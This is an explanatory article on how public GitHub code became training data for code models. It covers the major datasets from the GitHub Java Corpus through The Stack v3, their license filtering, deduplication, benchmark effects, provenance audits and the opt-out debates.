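# Scraping public GitHub repositories to train code models

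## How public GitHub code became training data

Code models are machine-learning systems that write software. They learn from programs that people have written, and since the early 2010s researchers and companies have copied many of those programs from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. Each project on GitHub is kept in a repository, which holds the project's files and the history of changes to them. The site opened in April 2008. In 2012 GitHub counted 1.5 million people working on 2.5 million repositories. *A Dataset for GitHub Repository Deduplication* (2020) used records of 125 million projects as of June 2019, including copies of other projects.

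Anyone can read a public GitHub repository in a browser or copy all of it, including its history, with a single command, `git clone`. Copyright governs what they may do with the code. It belongs to the author (or the author's employer) from the moment the code is written, and making the repository public does not end it. Other people need permission, which programmers usually give through a license, a standard legal text that they add to the repository as a file.

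Permissive licenses, such as the MIT License, Apache 2.0 and the BSD licenses, allow nearly any reuse. A company can put an MIT-licensed date parser into a product it sells and keep the rest of the product's code secret. Copyleft licenses also allow reuse, but they require works derived from the code to be released under the same terms. If the date parser were under the GNU General Public License (GPL), a company that distributed a product built from it would have to publish that product's source code under the GPL too. Unlicensed code is code for which nobody can find a license. A student who uploads a homework project without a license file lets everybody read it but doesn't give them general permission to reuse it.

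Many licenses also contain an attribution condition, which requires copies of the code to include the author's name, copyright notice or license text. Anyone who copies the MIT-licensed date parser, for example, must keep its line "Copyright 2015 Jane Doe" and the license text. The table of license terms in *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, And other SoTA* (2025) lists preservation of the copyright notice as a requirement of MIT, Apache 2.0, BSD and the GPL. A collector who avoids copyleft by keeping only permissively licensed code therefore still has to address attribution.

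### Learning by predicting the next token

Code models learn by guessing what comes next. Software first splits each file into tokens, which are names, symbols, keywords or pieces of them, and training then adjusts the model until it gives a high probability to the token that in fact follows. Allamanis and Sutton (2013), in *Mining Source Code Repositories at Massive Scale using Language Modeling*, used a simple version that works by counting. Their model looked at two tokens and predicted the third:

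$$P(t_3 \mid t_1, t_2) = \frac{c(t_1\,t_2\,t_3)}{c(t_1\,t_2)}$$

Here *c* is the number of times a sequence occurs in the training files. If `int i` occurs 1,000 times and `=` follows it 900 times, it gets a probability of 0.9. In practice, such models smooth the counts to leave some probability for sequences that never occurred. Without smoothing, if a pair of tokens occurs only once, the token that followed it gets a probability of 1. This is a crude form of memorization, which is a model's ability to reproduce passages of its training data closely or word for word.

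Later models replaced the table of counts with a neural network and the two tokens with a much longer stretch of text, but the objective stayed the same. As Xu, Alon and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code*, models such as OpenAI's Codex still predict each token from the tokens before it. Nobody has to label the files for this kind of training, so any file can be used, which largely explains why people started collecting so many.

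### The first collections

Researchers gathered code in bulk before GitHub existed. In 2007, Linstead, Rigor and colleagues collected 4,632 Java projects, with over 38 million lines of code, from SourceForge and Apache for *Mining Internet-Scale Software Repositories*. Allamanis and Sutton later built the GitHub Java Corpus, which had 14,807 projects and 352 million lines, about nine times as many. They found the projects through GitHub's public stream of events and kept those that somebody had forked (copied in order to change) at least once. They used forks as a sign of quality, assuming that people seldom fork bad projects. About 1,000 projects shared parts of their change history, which suggested they were undeclared copies, so Allamanis and Sutton selected by hand the ones that looked like originals.

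The extra data made the model better at predicting code. On projects outside its training data, its uncertainty averaged 4.9 bits per token, compared with the 6 bits that Hindle and colleagues had reported after training on at most 135 projects. This is roughly like choosing among 30 equally likely tokens instead of 64.

The steps that Allamanis and Sutton describe don't include a license check. On the corpus's download page, *GitHub Java Corpus* (2013), they say that the code "is not ours but is open-source" and ask users to respect each project's license.

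Cloning thousands of repositories is slow. In June 2016, Google and GitHub made much of that work unnecessary by putting a snapshot of open-source GitHub on BigQuery, Google's service for searching very large tables. GitHub's *Making open source data more available* (2016) lists over 3 terabytes of data, covering 2.8 million repositories and the contents of 163 million files in their latest revision. Google's *GitHub on BigQuery* (2016) lists almost 2 billion files, presumably because Google counted every path at which a file appears, and the same file often appears in many places.

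This dataset became the common source because researchers could extract every Python file with one query in SQL, the standard database language, without writing a crawler. The tables also carried license labels, so researchers could select only MIT-licensed projects, for example. According to GitHub (2017), the tables covered all projects with open source licenses, which excluded unlicensed code, at least in principle.

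Meta did something close to that for the first LLaMA, a general language model. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, kept only the projects in the BigQuery data that were under Apache, BSD and MIT licenses. This left 328 GB, which supplied 4.5% of the training mix. They also removed boilerplate such as file headers, which is sensible if the aim is a better model. But many programmers put their copyright notices in headers, so this step probably deleted much of the text that those licenses require copies to carry.

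Husain, Wu and colleagues at GitHub and Microsoft Research built the CodeSearchNet dataset for a search engine that finds code from a description in plain English (*CodeSearchNet Challenge*, 2019). They started from public repositories that at least one other project used, sorted them by forks and stars (a star is a user's bookmark), and extracted individual functions. The dataset contains about 6.5 million functions in six programming languages, 2.3 million of them with documentation.

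Unlike the Java Corpus, this one had a license rule. Husain and colleagues removed every project that had no license or whose license did not explicitly permit redistribution of parts of the project. The rule as they state it still allows copyleft code, because the GPL permits redistribution under certain conditions.

EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, went back to scraping GitHub in the summer of 2020 to build The Pile, an 825 GiB collection of text from 22 sources. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes the process, which took a lot of work that BigQuery users avoided. GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results per query, so the group ran many small queries, each limited to a narrow range of repository sizes, to find all repositories with more than 100 stars and less than 1 GB of files. It cloned each repository with a time limit of 300 seconds and discarded files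 over 100 kB, most of which were repetitive machine-generated code or data. It then randomly sampled 95 GiB, about 19 million files, from the remaining 631 GiB.

Gao and colleagues describe no rule about licenses, but they do ask whether data is public, whether collecting it complied with the host's terms of service, and whether the people who wrote it consented. They treat unclear consent as no consent. They judge that the GitHub code meets the first two conditions but not the third, and rely instead on fair use, the US doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission.

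*Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) reports that nobody notified the people whose data went into the collection. It puts the whole collection under the MIT License and describes the GitHub files as possibly under limited licensing but "not copyrighted as far as we are aware". This is backwards, because an open-source license is a permission from a copyright owner, so code that has one is normally under copyright. An MIT label on the collection also could not change the terms of 19 million files that other people wrote.

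### Codex and the open copies of it

OpenAI collected the training set for Codex in May 2020, from far more repositories than the other training sets used. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) report in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that it contained 179 GB of unique Python files under 1 MB, taken from 54 million public repositories.

They then threw out files that a program had probably generated, files whose lines averaged more than 100 characters, files with any line longer than 1,000 characters, and files in which letters and digits made up only a small share of the text. They give no reasons, but the reasons are easy to supply:

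- Generated code is repetitive, and a model learns little from it about how people program.
- Hand-written lines seldom average 100 characters. A file where they do often holds data.
- A single line of 1,000 characters is usually an embedded block of data, or code that a tool has squeezed together.
- A file with few letters and digits is mostly punctuation and spacing, with little program in it.

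Filtering left 159 GB, a cut of 11%. The process is hard to reproduce exactly. Xu and colleagues found the description ambiguous about how OpenAI recognized duplicates and generated files, and about the minimum share of letters and digits a file needed.

These filters all concern quality. Chen and colleagues mention no license rule in their account of the data, and they probably didn't apply one, given the number of repositories. They used 54 million, almost twenty times the 2.8 million open-source repositories in the BigQuery snapshot. Even allowing for four years of growth, it is unlikely that so many had clear licenses, so the set very probably included copyleft and unlicensed code.

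"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" discusses the law only briefly. It says that training on internet data such as public GitHub repositories had "previously been identified as an instance of 'fair use'", citing a 2019 paper by O'Keefe and colleagues rather than a court ruling. It applies similar reasoning to passwords and other secrets that programmers leave in their code, treating any such data as already compromised because the repositories were public.

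The model was a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model at the time, trained further on this code. It solved 28.8% of 164 short Python problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. This was a striking result in 2021, though later models have long since surpassed it.

OpenAI published neither the weights of Codex nor its training data, so other people tried to build similar models openly. One of these, CodeParrot, started as a textbook exercise. The O'Reilly chapter *Training Transformers from Scratch* discusses GitHub Copilot, the product that Codex powers, and then shows how to build a small Python model of the same general kind. The data came from a BigQuery query, given in *CodeParrot Dataset* by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The query returned about 22 million Python files (180 GB), each with a license label. *CodeParrot Dataset Cleaned* lists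 the filters applied to these files. They are the Codex filters, with thresholds added where OpenAI gave none, such as a minimum of 25% letters and digits, plus the removal of exact duplicates. About 5.4 million files remained, some 50 GB. None of the listed steps uses the license labels. Hugging Face later released a version in several languages, drawn from the same source in March 2022, and warned users that the code might contain passwords.

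In October 2021, Xu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University cloned GitHub repositories to build their own training data for the PolyCoder model. They tried to follow Codex's design where they could determine it. They took repositories with at least 50 stars in 12 programming languages, up to about 25,000 per language, and collected 631 GB. Dropping very large and very short files reduced this to 424 GB. Removing exact duplicates then cut the number of files by nearly 30% and left 254 GB. This much copying among popular projects means that a repository's owner is often not the author of everything in it. Their description of the data contains no license rule either.

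### Copilot

In June 2021, GitHub announced Copilot, which runs inside a programmer's editor and suggests the next lines of code as the programmer types. GitHub built it with OpenAI, and Chen and colleagues describe the model behind it as a distinct production version of Codex. GitHub began charging for Copilot a year after the announcement.

Copilot made scraping more consequential than it had been when it was mostly a research practice. Someone who downloaded the Java Corpus got whole files, with any notices the authors had put in them, while a Copilot user got a few lines with no author or license attached and could add them to software that had its own license terms. If those lines came from a GPL project, neither the user nor the original author would know. The company selling the tool also hosted the authors' repositories.

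OpenAI's researchers expected their model to reproduce training code only rarely. Chen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ziegler in which fewer than 0.1% of generations appeared to match code from the training data, and they describe the matches as common expressions that recur throughout the language. A rate that low would rarely affect any one programmer, but a product that makes millions of suggestions could still produce thousands of matches. Programmers who cared about their license terms had no way to check whether their own code was being reproduced. In November 2022 a group of programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. That same autumn an open research project called BigCode released The Stack, a collection of GitHub code that it had selected by license.

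## Filtering by license in The Stack

BigCode, a project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, chose code for its dataset mainly by license. In *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) describe each step of building the first version and test whether the license filter makes a model perform worse. BigCode later changed the rule, so versions 2 and 3 contain much code that version 1 excluded.

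### Building the first version

BigCode took its list of repositories from GHArchive, an independent record of public events on GitHub, such as forks and comments. The events from January 2015 to March 2022 included 220.92 million repository names. GHArchive does not store the code itself, so BigCode tried to clone each repository, which took a couple of months on a cluster of computers. It succeeded for 137.36 million repositories, or 62%. Owners had deleted some of the others or made them private.

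The clones held 51.76 billion files, of which 5.28 billion were unique. Git, the software that records a repository's history, computes an identifier from each file's contents, so BigCode could recognize exact copies and store each file once. BigCode also skipped binary files, such as images, and most other files over 1 MB, which left 92.36 TB.

Next, BigCode looked for each repository's license. GHArchive already listed a license for 26.4 million repositories, whose owners had chosen it through GitHub's website. For the others, BigCode used go-license-detector, a program that searches a repository for license texts and returns guesses with confidence scores. Kocetkov and colleagues report finding no license for 112.51 million repositories, 82% of the total. MIT was the most common license at 9.6%, followed by Apache 2.0 at 2.7%. The 82% may be slightly too high, because only 110.9 million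 repositories lacked a GHArchive label.

A repository counted as permissive only if every license file the detector found in it looked permissive. An MIT project therefore failed if it bundled a GPL library and that library's license file. The rule for individual files was looser. A file qualified if at least one repository containing it was permissive, even if someone had copied it there from a GPL project. BigCode deliberately left out copyleft code because copyleft advocates had objected strongly that models and their output might violate those licenses.

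In the 30 languages that BigCode released, the license filter cut the code from 29.6 TB to 3.1 TB and the number of files from 1.63 billion to 317 million. It kept about half of the Rust code and a quarter of the Python code, but only 1.3% of the SQL.

The first list of permissive licenses mistakenly included the MPL, LGPL and EPL, which are weak copyleft licenses. Changes to code under these licenses must stay under the same terms, but people may combine the code with code under other terms. BigCode learned of the mistake after finishing its experiments. In version 1.1, it removed the files under these licenses and adopted the list of the Blue Oak Council, an organization that classifies permissive licenses. BigCode's *Datasets* gives the new total as 193 licenses, up from 18, and the number of languages as 358. The longer list more than made up for the removed files, and the data for the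 original 30 languages grew to 3.4 TB.

### Removing near-duplicates

After all this, the dataset still contained many near-duplicates, such as two copies of a file with different years in the copyright notice. BigCode compared files by the words in them, using a measure called Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two files share divided by the number of different words in both together:

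$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose two files each contain 20 distinct words. If they share 19, they have 21 distinct words between them, and their similarity is 19/21, or 0.90. If they share 18, the similarity is 18/22, or 0.82. BigCode set the threshold at 0.85, so it would treat the first pair as near-duplicates and keep both files in the second.

Comparing 317 million files directly is impractical because they form about 50 quadrillion pairs. MinHash instead reduces each file to a short list of numbers. It assigns every word a random number and records the lowest one in each file. In the pair with 21 distinct words, 19 of them shared, each word is equally likely to have the lowest number. The two files have the same minimum only if that word is a shared one, so the chance of a match is 19/21, which is also their Jaccard similarity.

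BigCode repeated this with 256 different numberings. The first pair should match in about 232 of them and the second in about 209, so the share of matches is a good estimate of the similarity. Locality-sensitive hashing puts files whose lists partly agree into the same bucket, and the program then compares only files that share a bucket.

This step removed 38.6% of the permissively licensed files and 53.7% of their volume, which left 1.45 TB.

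### What the filter costs a model

Kocetkov and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on different selections of Python files. They tested the models on HumanEval, the 164 problems OpenAI had used for Codex, and on MBPP, which has 500 test problems.

Their main measure was pass@100, the share of problems for which at least one of 100 generated programs passes the tests. To estimate it, they generated *n* = 200 programs per problem, counted the number *c* that passed, and calculated the chance that a random 100 of the 200 would include a correct one:

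$$\text{pass@}100 = \text{average over problems of } \left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{100}}{\binom{n}{100}}\right]$$

Under pass@100, a problem counts for 0.5 if one of 200 programs is correct and 0.97 if five are. This is generous, because a programmer would still have to find a correct program among 100. The stricter pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt works.

| Python training data | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@100 | MBPP pass@100 |
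|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 11.0% | 27.2% | 45.0% |
| Permissive, near-duplicates removed | 13.9% | 37.0% | 54.7% |
| All licenses | 13.1% | 36.7% | 53.6% |
| All licenses, near-duplicates removed | 16.6% | 44.0% | 61.0% |

When near-duplicates were removed from both datasets, the license filter lowered scores by 7 points on HumanEval and 6 on MBPP. Kocetkov and colleagues stress that a model trained on the permissive data, also without near-duplicates, matched a Codex model of similar size, which scored 36.3% on HumanEval pass@100. The first comparison is the fair one, because anyone can remove near-duplicates from any dataset.

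The gap may be larger than that. Some training files contained HumanEval problems. When retrained without those files, the model scored 36.0% with permissively licensed code and 45.5% with code under all licenses.

Seven points on HumanEval is only 11 or 12 problems, so chance could explain part of the difference. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the model trained on permissive code did worse on both tests and on every measure. The most likely cause is the amount of code. Each model trained on 236 billion tokens, regardless of dataset size. The permissive Python set held about 26 billion tokens, assuming about three bytes per token as in BigCode's later training data, so the model went through it about nine times. The all-license set was almost four times as large before near-duplicate removal and contained much more distinct code.

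These results cover only one programming language and models that are tiny by current standards. They can't be used to estimate how many points the filter would lower a large model's score, because a large model trains on many languages and a lot of ordinary text.

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) provide newer evidence from larger models in *The Common Pile v0.1*. They collected 8 TB of text that is in the public domain or under a license allowing anyone to use, change and share it. Their code came mainly from the openly licensed part of The Stack v2. They cut it from 4.8 TB to 260 GB, largely by keeping 15 programming languages and, within those, only the files that a classifier rated as educational and well documented. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, both called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The 1-trillion-token model beat models of the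 same size and training length, including the first LLaMA, by a wide margin on HumanEval and MBPP.

So a model can learn to program fairly well from openly licensed code. But comparing Comma with LLaMA can't isolate the effect of filtering code by license, because LLaMA's GitHub code was also permissively licensed. The two models differed much more in the amount of code they trained on and the licensing of their other text. Code from The Stack supplied 13% of Comma's training tokens, while GitHub code supplied 4.5% of LLaMA's. Qwen3 8B, which trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than Comma on most benchmarks, but Kandpal and colleagues caution that it had too much training for a fair comparison.

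### StarCoderData

BigCode made its training set, StarCoderData, from version 1.2 of The Stack. BigCode's *StarCoder Training Dataset* gives its size as 783 GB in 86 languages, or about 250 billion tokens. This includes 54 GB of GitHub issues (discussions of bugs and requests), 32 GB of commits (recorded changes to code) and 13 GB of Jupyter notebooks, which mix code with text and results.

Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) describe in *StarCoder* how they cleaned the data. They kept languages that had more than 500 MB of data or ranked among the most popular, but left out Swift by mistake. Eighteen volunteers looked through samples of files with 300 different extensions, and the team dropped 36 extensions as a result. JSON files, which mostly hold data, shrank from 338 GB to less than 6 GB. The team took commits from BigQuery, using only repositories with the same licenses as The Stack.

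The team removed near-duplicates with a similarity threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.85. The lower threshold alone would count more files as copies, but the comparison now used sequences of five words. Changing one word in the middle of a file changes five sequences, so two similar files score lower than they would if the program compared single words.

To remove personal data, the team paid 1,399 people in 35 countries to mark names, email addresses, passwords and similar details in 12,000 files, then trained a model on these examples to find more. The model was good at finding names, email addresses and IP addresses, but less reliable on passwords and keys (the secret codes that programs use to log in to services).

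Li and colleagues recognized that code authors put their names in license headers voluntarily, to get credit, and that these names may not need masking. But the redaction model could not reliably distinguish them from names elsewhere, so it probably removed many names from copyright notices that the licenses require copies to keep.

BigCode trained StarCoderBase, a model with 15.5 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens, about four passes over the data. It then trained the model on another 35 billion tokens of Python to make StarCoder. Both models matched or outperformed code-cushman-001, a commercial OpenAI code model of the time, even though BigCode had filtered its training data by license.

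StarCoderData is still in use. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, used it for 7% to 12% of each pre-training stage of an Italian language model, or around 225 billion tokens in total. They describe the data as permissively licensed and present their model as compliant with the EU's AI Act. The licensing description is right for StarCoderData, apart from errors in license detection, but would be wrong for the later versions of The Stack.

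### Unlicensed code in versions 2 and 3

If a student had uploaded a homework project without a license file in 2021, BigCode would have cloned the repository for version 1 of The Stack, found no license and left out any file that did not also appear in a permissively licensed repository.

Version 2, described in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024), started from Software Heritage, a nonprofit archive of source code. BigCode extracted the latest copy of each GitHub repository that the archive held in September 2023. GHArchive had no license label for 96.93% of these repositories. BigCode then searched the repositories themselves for licenses with the ScanCode Toolkit, so the 96.93% figure is not the share of unlicensed code.

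BigCode ran ScanCode on files whose names suggested that they might contain or mention a license, such as `LICENSE` or `README.md`, and applied any license it found to everything in the same folder and its subfolders. This is more precise than giving a whole repository one label, but it can miss licenses. If a programmer puts a GPL notice only at the top of each source file, this method misses it and the code looks unlicensed.

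Version 2 of The Stack added unlicensed files, such as a student's homework, but still excludes code under copyleft and commercial licenses. Lozhkov and colleagues say they excluded copyleft code because they were unsure how the copyleft community felt about training and because there was relatively little of it. Unlicensed code probably makes up most of version 2, since the openly licensed part that went into the Common Pile was 4.8 TB and version 2 has 32.1 TB even after near-duplicate removal.

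BigCode trained three StarCoder2 models on this data, with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. The smallest matched or outperformed the first StarCoderBase, which was five times its size. But the smaller model trained on at least three times as many tokens, including issues, documentation and other text, so nobody can tell how much the unlicensed code contributed.

Hugging Face released version 3 in July 2026. Its researchers crawled GitHub directly instead of using an archive, and finished on August 7, 2025. According to Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, the crawl covered 224 million repositories and 43.9 billion files. The dataset lists 28.3 billion of these files by name only, because they were binary, too large or in no recognizable programming language. The full version has 113.7 TB of code, and a cleaned training set has 15.9 TB from 173 million repositories.

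Hugging Face sorts files into three groups. A file is "permissive" if ScanCode found at least one permissive license for it and no conflicting one, "no_license" if ScanCode found no license, and "non_permissive" otherwise. Both releases exclude only the "non_permissive" files. The student's homework is therefore in version 3 as well, which includes the text itself, while version 2 had only an identifier for looking the file up at Software Heritage. The homework would still be included if the student had added an MIT license before the crawl, but adding the GPL would have kept it out.

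| | Version 1 (2022) | Version 2 (2024) | Version 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Clones of GitHub repositories | Software Heritage archive | Direct crawl of GitHub |
| Code up to | 2022 | 2023 | August 2025 |
| Unlicensed code | Excluded | Included | Included |
| Copyleft code | Excluded, except weak copyleft in 1.0 | Excluded | Excluded |
| Full size | 6.4 TB | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
| Training set | About 200 billion tokens | About 550 billion tokens | About 4.9 trillion tokens |

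Part of the growth comes from changes in near-duplicate removal. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an account of the release, reports that a bug made version 2 discard more files than intended. Version 3 checks each pair's estimated similarity before it groups files. The training set keeps one file from each group, the one whose repository has the most stars. Repository age is only the last tiebreaker, so a popular copy can replace the original.

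### Is silence permission?

The student never gave general permission to reuse the homework, and neither a license on the whole dataset nor The Pile's MIT label can grant it. Hugging Face released version 3 under ODC-By, an open license for databases. Kandpal and colleagues point out that this license does not cover the individual documents in a collection. Hugging Face tells users to follow the original license of each file, but the student's homework doesn't have one.

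Including unlicensed code can therefore be justified only if training needs no permission. Kocetkov and colleagues mention the view that copyright exceptions such as fair use probably cover training. If they do, it makes no legal difference whether the homework has a license, and leaving it out only makes the dataset smaller and less like the code people write. But the same argument would allow GPL code, so fair use can't justify a rule that accepts the homework and rejects a GPL project, whose author has at least allowed reuse on certain conditions.

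Respect for people's wishes could explain the rule. Copyleft advocates have objected to training, while a student who never thought about licenses may not mind. Some of these authors surely don't mind, but their silence is poor evidence of that, since many have probably never heard of The Stack and so could not have asked for removal. Kocetkov and colleagues said they wanted to "give developers agency over their source code" and called the choice of permissive licenses their first step. Versions 2 and 3 dropped that step for the largest group of repositories.

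The rule also creates a perverse incentive for programmers who want to keep their code out of The Stack. They do better to add the GPL, which lets everyone reuse the code, than to leave it unlicensed and grant no rights.

Version 3 labels every file, so a developer who wants explicit permission can drop the "no_license" files with a line or two of code. This comes close to restoring version 1's rule, provided the author chose the license that ScanCode found.

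## Tracing code to its authors and letting them opt out

The license ScanCode finds for a file may not be the one its author chose. To check, a collector needs the file's provenance, the record of where it came from, who wrote it and which license it was first published under.

The record of who wrote a piece of code is easy to lose. Git stores the author of each change in a repository, but if a programmer pastes in a file from another project, Git records that programmer as the one who added it. A fork keeps the history but belongs to a different account. Some authors put a notice with their name and license at the top of every file, but many don't, and anyone who copies a file can delete the notice. Without a notice, collectors have to rely on the license of the repository where the file is now. This allows license laundering, in which someone republishes code, by mistake or on purpose,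 under a license its author did not give it.

Suppose Ana publishes `parser.c` in a GPL repository, with a notice at the top of the file. Ben copies the file into his MIT-licensed project and deletes the notice. The filter for version 1 of The Stack would reject Ana's repository, but it would find only the MIT license in Ben's and accept his copy. If Ana then opted out, BigCode would remove the repositories under her username, but Ben's copy would stay in the dataset.

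Ben's copy would have qualified even if he had kept the notice, because a file needed to appear in only one permissively licensed repository, and BigCode judged repositories mainly by their license files. Kocetkov and colleagues ask users to report wrongly copied files that get into the dataset this way. Versions 2 and 3 include unlicensed code, so Ben's project would not need a license at all.

The dataset may also list a file under a different repository from the one where its author published it. If several permissively licensed repositories contain the same file, the dataset shows only the first in alphabetical order, according to BigCode's *Dataset Card for The Stack*.

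### What audits have found

In *An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements in Large Language Model Training Datasets*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2024) measured how often copyleft code appears in training datasets. They listed 53 language models trained on code and compared the available training datasets with their own collection of strong copyleft code, such as GPL projects. Of 514 million files, 38 million (7.4%) exactly matched a file in that collection. Of 171 million files whose opening comments they examined, 16 million (9.4%) had a strong copyleft license in those comments. Every dataset they examined had license conflicts of this kind.

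The comments are better evidence than the exact matches. A GPL project may lawfully include MIT-licensed files, so an exact match doesn't show which license came first, and some of the 38 million files were probably permissive from the start. A GPL notice inside a file usually comes from its author. But both counts miss some laundered code. If Ben had deleted Ana's notice and changed a line of her code, neither count would have included his copy.

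A file's history across many projects can help trace its origin. In *Cracks in The Stack* (2025), Jahanshahi and Mockus compared version 2 of The Stack with the version histories of open source projects. They found that BigCode had misidentified where some files came from and had therefore included code under non-permissive licenses. They also found that 17% of the file versions in the dataset had newer versions, and that 17% of those newer versions fixed bugs. Better provenance data would also help collectors avoid outdated code.

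Even when a permissive label is correct, the notice the license requires may be missing. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, traced datasets on Hugging Face to the models trained on them, and then to GitHub applications that load those models. They examined 28,724 of these chains in which all three parts were labeled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD. They used ScanCode to look for the license text and a copyright notice.

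Of the 16,408 GitHub applications in these chains, 74.2% had both, compared with only 2.3% of the datasets and 3.2% of the models. The applications are a selective sample, because each uses an AI model, contains Python code and has at least one star. Still, about a quarter of them lacked something that people who copy the code would need to comply with its license, so even a collector who saved every file in such a repository couldn't pass on the missing notice.

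### Looking up code and asking for its removal

In November 2022, BigCode released *Am I in The Stack?*, a lookup tool for developers. They enter a GitHub username and choose a version of The Stack, and the tool lists the repositories under that name. Its source code shows that it searches only by the repository owner's username. If it finds nothing, it displays "No, your code is not in The Stack." Ana would get this message for version 1, even though that version contains Ben's copy of her file.

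BigCode built a full-text search for StarCoder's training data. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes the search as a way to check where a model's output came from. A developer whose code was copied under the wrong license might also use it to find the copy, and could then report the license by email.

BigCode's first opt-out procedure was slow. Developers filled in a form with their username and email address, and BigCode invited them to a private repository, where they had to open an issue to prove that they controlled the account. BigCode checked each request by hand and had to remove either all of a user's public repositories or none. In March 2023 it simplified the process. The lookup tool now prepares a request that the developer posts as an issue on GitHub, and BigCode can check automatically that the username matches. Developers can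 choose which repositories to remove and also ask for the removal of commits and issues.

When an author opts out, BigCode removes their code from the next release and stores the request so that the code stays out of later ones. It planned to update the dataset every three months, and promised to stop distributing it in its current form if it could no longer maintain it.

Removing code from a new release does not delete it from older copies. People who download The Stack must agree to update to the most recent usable version, and BigCode collects their email addresses so it can notify them, but they have to replace the files themselves. Hughes and colleagues report that The Stack had been downloaded 50,200 times by May 2023.

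### How many people have opted out

Few people opted out at first. *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li et al., 2023) reports nine requests by October 31, 2022, covering 299 repositories. BigCode had already excluded 161 of these because they had no permissive license, and it removed the other 138 from version 1.1 of The Stack. By the time it processed the data for StarCoder, 44 people had opted out.

The number of opt-out requests then grew quickly. In *Opt-out form*, a discussion on Hugging Face's website, a user counted more than 1,700 requests on GitHub by November 2024 and noted that BigCode appeared not to have acted on the earliest ones.

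BigCode did not keep to its three-month schedule. Version 1.2 left out code whose owners had requested removal by February 9, 2023. The next update, version 1.3, covers requests made before July 29, 2026, so someone who asked in March 2023 waited more than three years for removal from version 1.

Version 1.3 of The Stack also drops repositories whose owners no longer have a GitHub account. This helps people who left GitHub without ever hearing of the dataset, but not those who deleted a repository and kept their account.

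Before releasing version 3, Hugging Face applied the opt-outs it had received, and it says it will apply new ones before each patch release. Its crawler skipped forks with fewer than five stars, which should leave fewer copies of a project after its owner opts out. The full version also makes copies easier to find, because it lists every repository that contains each unique file and puts near-duplicates into numbered groups.

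Hugging Face could use this information to remove copies of an opted-out file from the training data too, even when they come from other people's repositories, but in its documentation it promises to remove only the repositories whose owners opted out. Removing the copies could be unfair to other developers. If the file was MIT-licensed, another project may have copied it lawfully, and that project's owner may be happy for models to train on it.

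Opting out does not change a model that has already trained on the code. Hughes and colleagues describe removing specific information from a trained model as an open technical challenge. The reliable alternative is to retrain the model without the data, which is expensive.

In *Legal issue(s)*, the developer arborelia complained that Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1 of the dataset, which contained arborelia's code and had been used to train StarCoder2. The lookup tool showed that BigCode had removed the code from version 2.1. Requiring downloaders to update can keep the code out of future training runs, but it can't undo StarCoder2's training.

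### Opt-out or prior consent?

Hughes and colleagues justify the opt-out mainly in terms of licenses. People who choose an open source license often want others to reuse their code, so BigCode took the license as a sign of willingness. But many of them chose their licenses before code models existed, so BigCode added the opt-out for those who object to their code being used for training.

Hughes and colleagues also state that BigCode kept only code whose license has no attribution clause, because it could not guarantee that models would credit authors. This is wrong, because BigCode kept code under MIT and Apache 2.0, which both have such a clause.

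In early 2023, BigCode also sought developers' views through interviews and workshops with 50 people, mostly from North America and Europe. Most felt neutral or positive about models training on their permissively licensed code, and nobody interviewed wanted to opt out. But BigCode found these people through the Alan Turing Institute, a related research community and two events about open data and data rights, so they may have been unusually interested in projects like this one. Their answers were also about permissively licensed code, so they are not evidence of developers' views on unlicensed code.

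Some of the people who opted out said BigCode should have asked first, or that using their code without paying them was unfair. Others thought their code was too poor to train on, or worried about personal information in it.

In the *Opt-out form* discussion, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, defended The Stack as more open and consensual than other companies' secret scraping. A developer replied that he had never given permission and that Hugging Face could simply have asked. The Stack isn't consensual, since BigCode never asked most of the authors, but Delangue is right that developers are better off with it than with a company that copies their code without telling them.

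The disagreement is harder to settle for code under a permissive license. In 2026, contributors to NixOS, a Linux-based operating system, debated it in *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*. One contributor wanted the project to withdraw its repositories. Another asked why anybody who objected to training would contribute to an MIT-licensed project, since the license lets people use the code "without restriction". The first replied that people can want others to benefit from their code without wanting it in a training set, and that training removes the copyright notice that the MIT license requires people to keep.

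The second contributor has the better argument about permission in general. The MIT License doesn't exclude uses that its authors didn't foresee, and programmers who want to exclude certain uses can choose other terms. But the permission is conditional, so the license settles the matter only if people using the code meet its condition or don't need a license.

Participants also disagreed on practical grounds. One saw little point in removal, because companies had probably trained on the code already. The contributor who wanted to withdraw answered that removal had no downside and might keep the code out of future models. Another was glad to have models train on his contributions, because the models would get better at helping people use NixOS.

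The contributor who objected could not opt out alone, because BigCode accepts requests only from a repository's owner, a rule it chose to match the way GitHub works. A participant offered to put the question to the project's Steering Committee. On a large project, the rule lets a few administrators decide for everyone who wrote the code. Asking for prior consent would not solve this by itself. If BigCode asked only the owner, the same administrators would decide, and if it asked every contributor, one person who didn't answer could keep the whole project out.

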